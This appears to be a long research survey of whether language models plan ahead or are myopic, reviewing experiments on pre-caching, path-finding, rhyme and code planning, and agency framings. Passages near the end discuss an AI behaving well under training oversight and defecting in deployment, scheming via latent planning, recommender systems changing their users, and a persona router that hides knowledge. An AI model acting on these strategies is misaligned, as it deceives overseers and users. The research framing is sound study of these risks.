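The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads a stream of random numbers and usually has to output the current one, but with probability $p$ it must output a sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. A small network does best if it computes each sine as soon as the number arrives. When $p$ is 0.01, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary model still computed it. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

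The gap was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. Another test gave a new network the ordinary model's earlier hidden states and trained it only to improve its prediction at the current position. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seemed to raise the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models rely mainly on breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help with later ones.

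Experiments on multiplication also showed signs of pre-caching. Padding the numbers with more zeros made the ordinary model more accurate, apparently because it used the extra positions for computation. The same padding made the myopic model less accurate.

The myopia gap grew with model size in a family of language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models had already been pretrained normally, and the experiment again used 64-token passages, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a big model trained from scratch on long documents. The 2023 post describes earlier, informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The cost of blocking these gradients also grew with size in those experiments, but the post gives no figures.

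In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If it learns to compute something at positions where that helps immediately, it may compute the same thing at positions where it doesn't help.

Circuit sharing weakens one of the forum post's arguments. Language models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as its name appears, although the next word is probably "is". The post treats this as preparation for later tokens. But a model may have learned to retrieve the tower's location because some training texts mention it straight after the name, and the model uses the same parameters when the next word is "is".

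Rofin and colleagues found that very small models trained on children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap is about six times the one for GPT-2, though the models and texts differed. Simple grammar didn't seem to depend on pre-caching, since the researchers could recover parts of speech from both kinds of model about equally well.

The gap can be large even if an ordinary model loses little accuracy on the next token. Some useful mechanisms need two steps, and the first may have no immediate use. For example, one layer may record which token came before each position so that a later layer can find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Myopic training can prevent the network from learning the first step at all, even if ordinary training could add it with little loss of accuracy.

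Rofin and colleagues also used the hidden states of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to train a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to this map than features that mainly affected the next one. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is good evidence about what a linear map can predict a few tokens ahead, but it doesn't rule out planning in particular tasks, which the next section covers.

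### When next-token training fails to teach planning

Training sometimes fails to find a solution that its own objective rewards. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a path-finding task. Several separate paths of equal length lead away from a central node, and one of them ends at a goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the central node and the goal. The model has to write the path from the central node to the goal.

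The difficult choice is the first node after the start. A model can find it by working backward from the goal, because only one connection leads into each node. Teacher forcing makes the remaining nodes much easier, because the model is given the true previous node and only has to look up the one connection that leaves it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later nodes no longer help it learn the backward search. It then has to learn to predict the first node separately, which requires a whole chain of correct steps. Training doesn't reward a partly correct chain, so the model has little to build on.

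The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different network design, on 200,000 examples. The models generally fitted the training paths perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than chance, which is 50% for two paths and 20% for five. When given a random first node, the models usually followed its path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes to the training supported this explanation. Models learned the task far better when they were trained to write the path backward, which makes every node easy to find. On some of the easier graphs, they also succeeded when the researchers hid the earlier nodes of the answer during training, which made the shortcut impossible.

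This failure differs from accumulating errors, in which a good next-token predictor makes occasional errors that add up over a long response. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token response has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. In the path-finding task, the model never learns to predict the first node well, even though a better prediction would lower its loss.

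Later research has narrowed the claim. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 50% result on graphs with two paths, but training the model to predict one additional token ahead raised accuracy to 100%. They then used a tree that branches at every step, so that seeing the previous node no longer reveals the next one. On this tree, models with ordinary next-token training began to learn the task, and results improved with more data and larger models.

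The benefit of predicting further ahead varied widely by task. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once, but on Countdown, an arithmetic game, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens still failed on a graph with five paths of length five, while a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved it.

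Next-token training can even solve the original path-finding problem if the model has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained each model on the individual connections of one large graph, then asked it for paths without listing the connections in the prompt. Models found the first node of unseen paths in graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, sometimes with 100% accuracy. They had learned similar internal representations for nodes on the same path, so they could identify the right first node almost directly from the goal.

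In her 2026 talk *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Aditi Raghunathan calls standard autoregression, or generating text one token at a time, "fundamentally myopic". *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of a weakness in open-ended tasks. On tasks such as discovering new connections in a graph, multi-token methods produced more varied and original answers. But "fundamentally" is too strong, given the successes with trees and memorised graphs. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, even the models trained to predict several tokens wrote their answers one token at a time.

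### When consequence-blindness lapses

Pretraining rewards consequence-blindness because the text is fixed. The same loss can have a different effect when the model helps to produce its own training data. This happens in filtered training, where a model learns to predict its own correct answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simple task with short solutions, which contain only the answer, and long ones, which also include the intermediate steps. In this task, a round of filtered training is equivalent to next-token prediction on a mixture of short and long solutions, but the proportions differ from those in the original data and are affected by the model's own outputs.

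In the two-token example, suppose a developer instead samples strings from the model and rewards it when the second token is easy to predict. Starting with `a` now earns more reward, because `b` always follows it. Training will raise the probability of `a`, whereas training on fixed strings pushed it back to 0.5. In reinforcement learning generally, a sampled token can earn reward through its effects on the rest of the response.

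*How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when a model is pretrained on text written by other models, though how this affects training is uncertain. Text that an earlier model wrote before training began is still fixed, so the new model gains nothing by trying to change it. But the new model may be learning to predict systems much like itself, and its own output may end up in a later model's training data, which creates a feedback loop between generations. The ordinary loss doesn't reward effects through that loop, but developers could create an incentive for them by choosing models or training methods according to how later generations perform.

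*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a similar problem in recommendation systems. Recommendations can change what users like or drive some users away, which changes the data the system receives. In the paper's simulated environment, meta-learning, in which an outer process improves how a system learns, could lead the system to raise its performance by changing its users.

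They also designed tests for such incentives. In the main test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma with its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises its reward at the next step, so a system that ignores the consequences of its actions will not cooperate. Systems that used meta-learning or Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed the tests. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a forum post, proposes applying this test to language models.

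The result would need careful interpretation, because a language model might cooperate only by imitating cooperative people in its training text. Consequence-blindness doesn't limit what a model can write. A model that accurately predicts what ambitious people write will produce plans for gaining power, even if it gives no weight to how those plans would benefit the model itself. The aim may belong to the character the model is predicting rather than to the model, a distinction discussed in a later section.

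### Training objective and learned aim

The path-finding models show why we can't infer how a model works from its training loss. A model can predict every training example perfectly either by tracing the path back from the goal or by memorising the first nodes and following the connections from there. On a new graph with five paths, the first method always succeeds, while the second succeeds about one time in five.

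A trained model does not necessarily pursue low loss or high reward. A loss or reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters. The finished model runs without that program, and it may not represent the number or try to improve it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to well-scored outputs. That could be an attempt to get a high score, but it could also be a habit, imitation, or an aim at something that usually accompanied high scores.

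*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) applies this argument to training on written reasoning. If graders reward reasoning that looks careful, a model may get better at writing it without making its actual computation any easier to see.

A short-sighted objective also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. If a model somehow acquired a long-term aim and recognised that it was in training, it could predict the next token accurately because doing so served that aim, and its loss would be as low as that of a model with no such aim. According to the 2023 post, the learned aim is more likely to match the training goal in prediction than in other kinds of training, but a match is not certain. Conversely, training that rewards distant outcomes can produce a model with no foresight if a fixed habit is enough to achieve them.

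Still, a loss function gives us some evidence of which errors training will tend to correct, provided that the data contain them and the gradient offers a way to improve. If a model favoured "a" as the first token in the fixed two-token collection, its loss on that token would rise above 0.693, and training would normally correct this. So pretraining on fixed text does not directly reward a model for making its text easier to predict. A model could still make its text easier to predict for some other reason, or in situations that its training data never covered, and we can't tell from the loss function whether it does.

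## Evidence of planning within a single response

The two-token model opens with *a* 65% of the time. We can't tell from its output whether it does so in order to write *b* next, but we might be able to tell from its activations. These are the numbers in its hidden states, which researchers can both read and change. Suppose the model already represents *b* before it writes anything, and researchers suppress that representation. If an opening *a* becomes less likely, the model was choosing *a* partly because of *b*, and if the probability of *a* doesn't change, the representation played no part in the choice.

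Only the first case is latent planning, in which a model represents a later token or idea internally and shapes earlier tokens to lead to it.

### Decoding later text

A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to predict something from another model's hidden states. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, define planning by what such methods can decode, so a model plans a paragraph if its activations contain information about the paragraph before it writes it. They tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters at the break between paragraphs. Text decoded from the activations had an average similarity of 0.55 to the real next paragraph. Text written with no context scored 0.20, and the model's own second attempt at the paragraph scored 0.82. Text written after the first five tokens of the paragraph were revealed scored 0.50, so the activations held roughly as much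 information as those five tokens.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that decoding a future token from a model's activations is not enough to show planning. For example, a model might output the even numbers in order, starting from 0. When it has reached 6, a probe could probably predict the 12 that comes three numbers later, because 12 follows from 6. But the model only has to add two each time, so it doesn't need to plan ahead. Probes can also pick up information that a model never uses.

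One safeguard is to compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the text. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, using 2,000 stories written by four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another model identified 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted the type of event better than base rates did for at least four events ahead, but they reliably beat the text-only predictors only for the next event. Beyond that, the probes may have found little more than what could be predicted from the story so far.

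### How far ahead decoding reaches

A probe learns patterns of its own, which makes its accuracy an uncertain guide to what the model represents. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

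Here $A$ summarises what the model computed while processing the prompt, and $B$ summarises its final hidden state just before a later token. The hidden states contain too many numbers for a direct estimate, so a separate network compresses each set into one code from a fixed list.

The researchers trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. In the grammar task, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens of output. In the path-finding task, it stayed high along the path. On short paths it was even higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, which would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal.

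Another experiment tested whether a model keeps track of options it doesn't take. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier computation shared 7.60 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.29 for the shorter paths and 1.82 for the longer ones.

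These are correlations, and the counting model would also do well on the horizon test. If it started from a different number each time, its first number would carry full information about all the later ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

Language models seem to plan only a short way ahead when they write out their reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on hidden states from 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The accuracy of a probe for the final answer stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, early hidden states roughly indicated the answer. A failed probe doesn't prove that information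 is absent, but this pattern fits a model that works out the answer as it writes.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer another explanation for short horizons. In their Bayesian account, a model weighs possible responses $s$ to a prompt $I$ according to

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

A prompt written by a person differs from the text the model produces, so at first many responses seem to fit and the prior $P(s)$ dominates. As the model writes more of its response, it becomes less uncertain, and its plan shifts before settling. An early plan would then predict later text badly even though the model had been planning from the start.

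In the first experiment, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. Hidden states predicted the next few guesses much better than distant ones. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the lists went on, until they explained almost 80% of the variance for Llama-3.1-8B and nearly all of it for Qwen-2.5-7B. The second experiment asked the models to continue a series of 64 random numbers from a bell curve. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued from 64 numbers it had generated itself, the average was 9.4. For Qwen the averages were 8.5 and 10.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

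The results fit the account, but they could also occur without a plan. The models in the first experiment always chose their most probable token, which can produce repetitive lists that are easy to predict for the same reason as 0, 2, 4, 6. The second experiment measured bias in the output without looking inside the models. Researchers have to change an early representation to find out whether it guides what comes later.

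### A causal definition

Researchers change activations in three main ways:

- Ablation sets part of a hidden state to zero.
- Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, such as the average difference between lines that end in a word like "pain" and lines that end in a word like "sick".
- Patching replaces a hidden state with the one the model had when it read a different prompt.

A change in the later text shows that the output depends on what the researcher altered, but this alone isn't evidence of planning. For planning, Hanna and Ameisen require a representation of a target that causes the model both to produce the target at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning).

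When a model completes the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning, but it would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was.

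*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test. An internal feature must point toward a particular future token. Suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the target, and remove the target from the output. This test is easier to automate but weaker in one respect, because the intermediate words can change even if they were not leading up to the target.

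Steering throughout a response is even weaker evidence of planning. At every step of generation, Jung and colleagues added the direction that their probe associated with social events. In OLMo, one of the four story-writing models, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and adding the opposite direction lowered it by 24 points. But the intervention was still active while the model wrote each event, so the effect need not have come from an earlier plan. The same method gave no such control in Gemma, whose activations produced the most accurate probes.

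### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with cases where one word depends on the next. Someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. Two other tasks require choosing between "is" and "are" before a number, and between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun. They examined the internals of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

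All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Smaller models could often compute the answer to the number questions and still write "there are 1 dog", so they had the information about the coming word but didn't use it to choose the verb.

To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the models wrote the article. Ablating such features made "an" less likely in cases the models had answered correctly. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models seem to write by default.

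The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features, including ones that promote articles, rather than directly, the way related words raise each other's probability. When the researchers boosted the feature while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. The model might instead store "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is harder to apply to "is 1", where the models also planned, though the "el/la" experiments were less successful.

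This is planning by the definition, but only one word ahead.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known case of longer planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

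When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". Changing the features at other positions had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

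This meets both conditions, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that passed their test for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and meaning combined. A model can therefore produce a good rhyme by improvising.

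Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines to complete as rhyming couplets. The largest model whose internals they examined rhymed about 60% of the time. When they steered the larger models by suppressing features for the original rhyme sound and boosting those for a new one, the models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which was evidence of forward planning. They tested for backward planning by removing the last word of the second line and having the steered model complete it. The new rhyme was equally likely whether the line came from the steered run or the original one, so steering had not made the earlier words a better lead-in to the new rhyme. In most cases the models wrote much of the line with little planning and then, near the end, used the first line to find the sound they needed. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes planned a short phrase such as "in the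 night".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3, toward a new rhyme by adding a vector at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced that rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to complete the line without steering or the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

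In their test of backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, so it pushed the model toward the new rhyme whatever the line contained. This could have hidden a small contribution from the line. In Maar and colleagues' test, only the line itself could favour the rhyme. That makes the test more sensitive, but a result above chance can come from the last two or three words, so it doesn't show that the model chose the rhyme before it began the line. The word "universal" therefore applies better to some preparation for the rhyme than to the kind of planning found in Claude.

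### Information present and information used

Where researchers intervene also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with patching in three model families. Probes trained at the line break could predict the upcoming rhyme word, and in the largest model of each family they clearly outperformed probes trained one token later. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the signal was specific to the rhyming task.

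Ma and Rui then copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

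Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models that used the information at the line break to produce the rhyme. Around its 30th layer, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, accounted for about 90% of the effect. In the other large models, the information was present at the line break but had almost no effect on the rhyme.

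The high figures in the middle column are weaker evidence of planning than they look. Patching the last word in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that used the first line only when producing the rhyme would respond in the same way. The same problem limits what we can conclude from Maar and colleagues' steering, which in most models worked only on the last word. They found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui's result for Gemma3 27B agrees with this.

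Ma and Rui's negative results are also limited, because they checked only whether the final rhyme changed, not whether the preceding words led up to it. A model could start preparing for the rhyme halfway through the second line by attending to the first, without having stored a plan at the line break. Both studies are consistent with such late planning, and Hanna and Ameisen saw signs of it in their largest model.

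### Planning in code

Planning is more useful in code, since an early choice can determine whether the rest of a program works. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36.

In one problem, the program had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. As the model began the first line of code with "digits", a feature associated with "sort" was already active. When that feature was suppressed, the model started with a different variable, never sorted the list, and failed the tests.

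Another example is less convincing. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, and the researchers traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the prompt specifies what to find, and a hidden state in these models can't use later text, so the feature couldn't have been a plan for this formula. Suppressing it still changed the program, so the test can evidently identify a feature as a plan when it matters for some other reason.

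The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In some failures it still planned, but toward the wrong token. For the tetrahedral number it had two competing targets, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. Maar and colleagues likewise found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text may add pressure to plan, because a model that writes the wrong article has to continue from it.

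### Distance and depth

A model can plan far ahead in the text with few steps of reasoning. For example, it can choose "rabbit" seven words early by retrieving a rhyme. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured the number of reasoning steps rather than distance in the text, using the star-shaped graphs from the previous section. The model had to name the first node on the path to a goal without writing out any reasoning, and training rewarded only that answer.

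A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to do better than chance on problems that required three steps of lookahead. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps after further training, and the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt. No model learned six-step problems directly, but some that had learned five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight steps. Models trained to write out the search handled twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

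So the limit came partly from what training could discover, not only from what the network could compute. Yan and colleagues explain short horizons differently. In their Bayesian account, the model can plan but begins with the wrong plan, whereas in the graph task it fails because it never learned a deep enough search. The two explanations could hold for different tasks, and neither study tests the other's explanation.

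### What this means for the framings

When Claude wrote "like a starving", it was preparing to write "rabbit". Treating each word as a separate decision, explained only by the words before it, would miss why Claude chose the phrase. A single decision can therefore span several tokens, which the token-as-action framing allows.

The studies also don't support treating the whole response as a single internal decision. The plans they found covered an article and its noun, a short phrase, a line of verse or part of a program. In the counting task, the answer wasn't decodable until the model had finished counting. A response can count as one action for assigning reward even if the model determines its content in many smaller pieces.

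Planning also doesn't show that a model has a goal about the world. People who write couplets often choose a rhyme first and build the line around it, so predicting their text well requires anticipating the rhyme. The targets in all these experiments are pieces of text, and a model can plan toward them without having a goal about the text's effects.

Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. A model that schemed without writing down its reasoning would need latent planning, so the ability matters for safety. But a model with no secret goal could equally use the ability to write poetry, and Hanna and Ameisen observed little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models.

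The interventions offer a way to distinguish the word Claude plans to use from the purpose that word serves. Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude switch to "habit", which also rhymes, as expected if the goal is to rhyme and "rabbit" is only a means. But injecting "green" often led Claude to build a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme, so the planned word controlled the line even when it defeated the plan's apparent purpose.

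## Whether the chooser is the same from token to token

The token-level soft Bellman equations compute the value of a token as if whatever chooses the next token has the same aim as whatever chose this one. In the two-token model, with a reward of 1 for ab, an opening a is worth something only because b may follow it. It leads to a reward of 1 if the second chooser shares the first's aim and always acts on it, but to 0.5 on average if the second token is random.

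This can change which first token is best. Suppose every string that starts with b now earns 0.6.

| What chooses the second token | Average reward after a | Average reward after b | Better first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooser that also wants the reward | 1 | 0.6 | a |
| A coin flip | 0.5 | 0.6 | b |
| A chooser that always writes a | 0 | 0.6 | b |

The first chooser has the same aim in every row. So anyone who explains a token as a step toward a later one also makes a claim about what will choose the later one.

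Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this claim. It estimates the value of a token from continuations that the current model writes, and an untrained model writes the second token at random, so training at first favours opening with b. The model can learn to write b after a only from samples that open with a, and those become rarer as it opens with b more often. Once it writes b after a more than 60% of the time, a becomes the better opening, but training may settle on opening with b before that happens.

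### One agent or a team of forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A response of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes. We can see these passes as one agent acting over time, like a person carrying out a plan over an afternoon, or see each pass as a separate decision-maker that acts once and has to coordinate with the others.

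The passes in this team have the advantage of sharing the same parameters, and later passes can also read the tokens and hidden states that earlier passes produced. But information flows only forward, so an early pass can take later passes into account only by predicting what they will do.

If every pass has the same aim and the right expectations, the best plan for the team is also the best policy for a single agent. But the team can still settle on a worse plan. If the second pass would write *a* after *a*, the first does best by opening with *b*, which earns 0.6, and the second pass's choice after *a* then has no effect on the reward. Neither pass can raise the reward by changing its behaviour alone, although together they could earn 1. Working backward from the last token, as the soft Bellman equations do, avoids this problem.

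We can't tell from the text whether a single agent or a well-coordinated team wrote it, but we can test whether early choices depend on what will choose the later tokens. For example, an experimenter could tell the model that a random program will pick the second token. A model that chose "a" first in order to reach "ab" should switch to "b", while a model with a fixed habit would still write "a".

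### Lonely Causal Decision Theory

Some researchers have proposed agents that deliberately don't coordinate with their later selves. They start from causal decision theory, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, recommends the option with the highest expected utility and counts only what the option would cause. A forum post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, modifies this into Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT). An LCDT agent makes a decision as follows:

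1. It starts with a causal model of the world in which some points are labelled as decisions, either its own or those of other agents.
2. It finds every causal path from its present decision to another decision and cuts the last link. This includes paths to its own later decisions.
3. It gives each of those decisions a fixed prior, a set of probabilities that doesn't depend on what it does now.
4. It picks the action with the highest expected utility in the altered model.

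In the example with the 0.6 reward, suppose the agent's prior probability for b as the second token is 0.5. It expects 0.5 from opening with a, so it opens with b and gets 0.6. But if it had opened with a, it would have written b next, because b would then immediately earn a reward of 1. With a prior of 0.9, it opens with a and gets 1.

LCDT doesn't rule out plans with several steps. The post gives the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because, under its prior, its later self will probably continue. One commenter noted that a prior on which the agent never does anything again would prevent such plans, but would also stop the agent from thinking a problem through in stages. A more realistic prior would allow both again.

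LCDT is meant to prevent deception. In one of the post's test problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its actions, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting earns 1 in training and ends the run, but earns 4 in deployment. Many agents would have a reason to cooperate until they reached deployment. An LCDT agent assumes it can't influence the overseer, so it sees no benefit in cooperating and always defects, which lets developers catch it in training.

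The same assumption makes the agent much less useful. It wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it believes asking has no effect. Its predictions can also become incoherent. A commenter imagined an agent that burns someone's kite and must still expect them to keep flying it. Another worry in the comments was that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its future self will act the same either way.

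*How LLMs are and are not myopic* suggests that consequence-blind agents can be seen as following LCDT. The match is loose, because a consequence-blind agent ignores every effect of its output, whereas an LCDT agent ignores only effects that pass through other decisions. In the example, the LCDT agent still takes into account that *a* is part of the rewarded string.

### A predictor that produces characters

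On another view, the network has no aim, and only the characters in its text do. Suppose a training collection comes from two authors, one who always writes ab and one who always writes aa. A good predictor always opens with a and then writes b half the time. The average reward after a is 0.5, as with a coin flip, but here that is because the first token doesn't reveal which author is writing. In longer strings, the second token would reveal the author, and the rest of the text would fit that author's aim.

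In general, a predictor of this kind computes

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_c P(c \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

where $c$ ranges over the characters or authors who might be writing. Each new token changes the probabilities of the characters, so the random draw of a token can change whose aim the later tokens serve.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a language model as a simulator and its characters as simulacra. They argue that a chatbot maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one, and narrows the range as the conversation continues. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, and there is no true self behind the characters.

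"Role play with large language models" describes a game of twenty questions with a chatbot. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it can't have chosen the object at the start.

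The test shows that the object wasn't fixed, but the model played the game consistently in each sample, since both answers fit the earlier ones. We could apply the same test to goals by regenerating an agent's next step many times and checking whether the steps lead to the same result. The outcome could vary with the model and the task. As the previous section described, Claude sometimes represents a rhyme word before it writes the line, and Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue.

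Their account concerns base models, which have had no reinforcement learning. They also accept that once a chatbot can affect the world, for instance by sending email, it matters less whether it is acting for itself or playing a character who does.

Training on prediction also doesn't settle what a model aims at. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this training to evolution, which selected human brains for reproduction even though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The comparison removes one argument that language models lack goals, but it gives no reason to think they have them.

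### Whether reinforcement learning creates a single agent

Critics of the simulator account argue that it fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, can't continue a game in the style of Magnus Carlsen after seeing his first 20 moves. It plays the moves that its training found most likely to win, whoever made the earlier ones. If developers keep rewarding a language model for results, it too might eventually come to pursue one aim throughout, whatever the text.

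*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, another forum post, suggests that even a predictor could move in this direction. As more of its training text comes from models like itself, it may learn to recognise its own output and model its influence on the world.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a position closer to the simulator account. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. They give two main reasons to expect the model's goals to belong to the Assistant: later training may teach the model little that is new, and reusing a character is an easier way to produce good responses than building a new agent from scratch.

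They are unsure how complete this account is, and they describe several alternatives:

- Operating system: the network only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters.
- Shoggoth, named after a fictional alien creature: the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.
- Actor: another humanlike character plays the Assistant and may distort the part.
- Author: the network simulates a whole story, which may turn out badly even if the Assistant means well.
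- Router: a simple mechanism switches between characters in a way that serves some goal.

Their example of a router shows how the system could have an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about those Olympics. Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so neither of them lies, but the system still hides what it knows.

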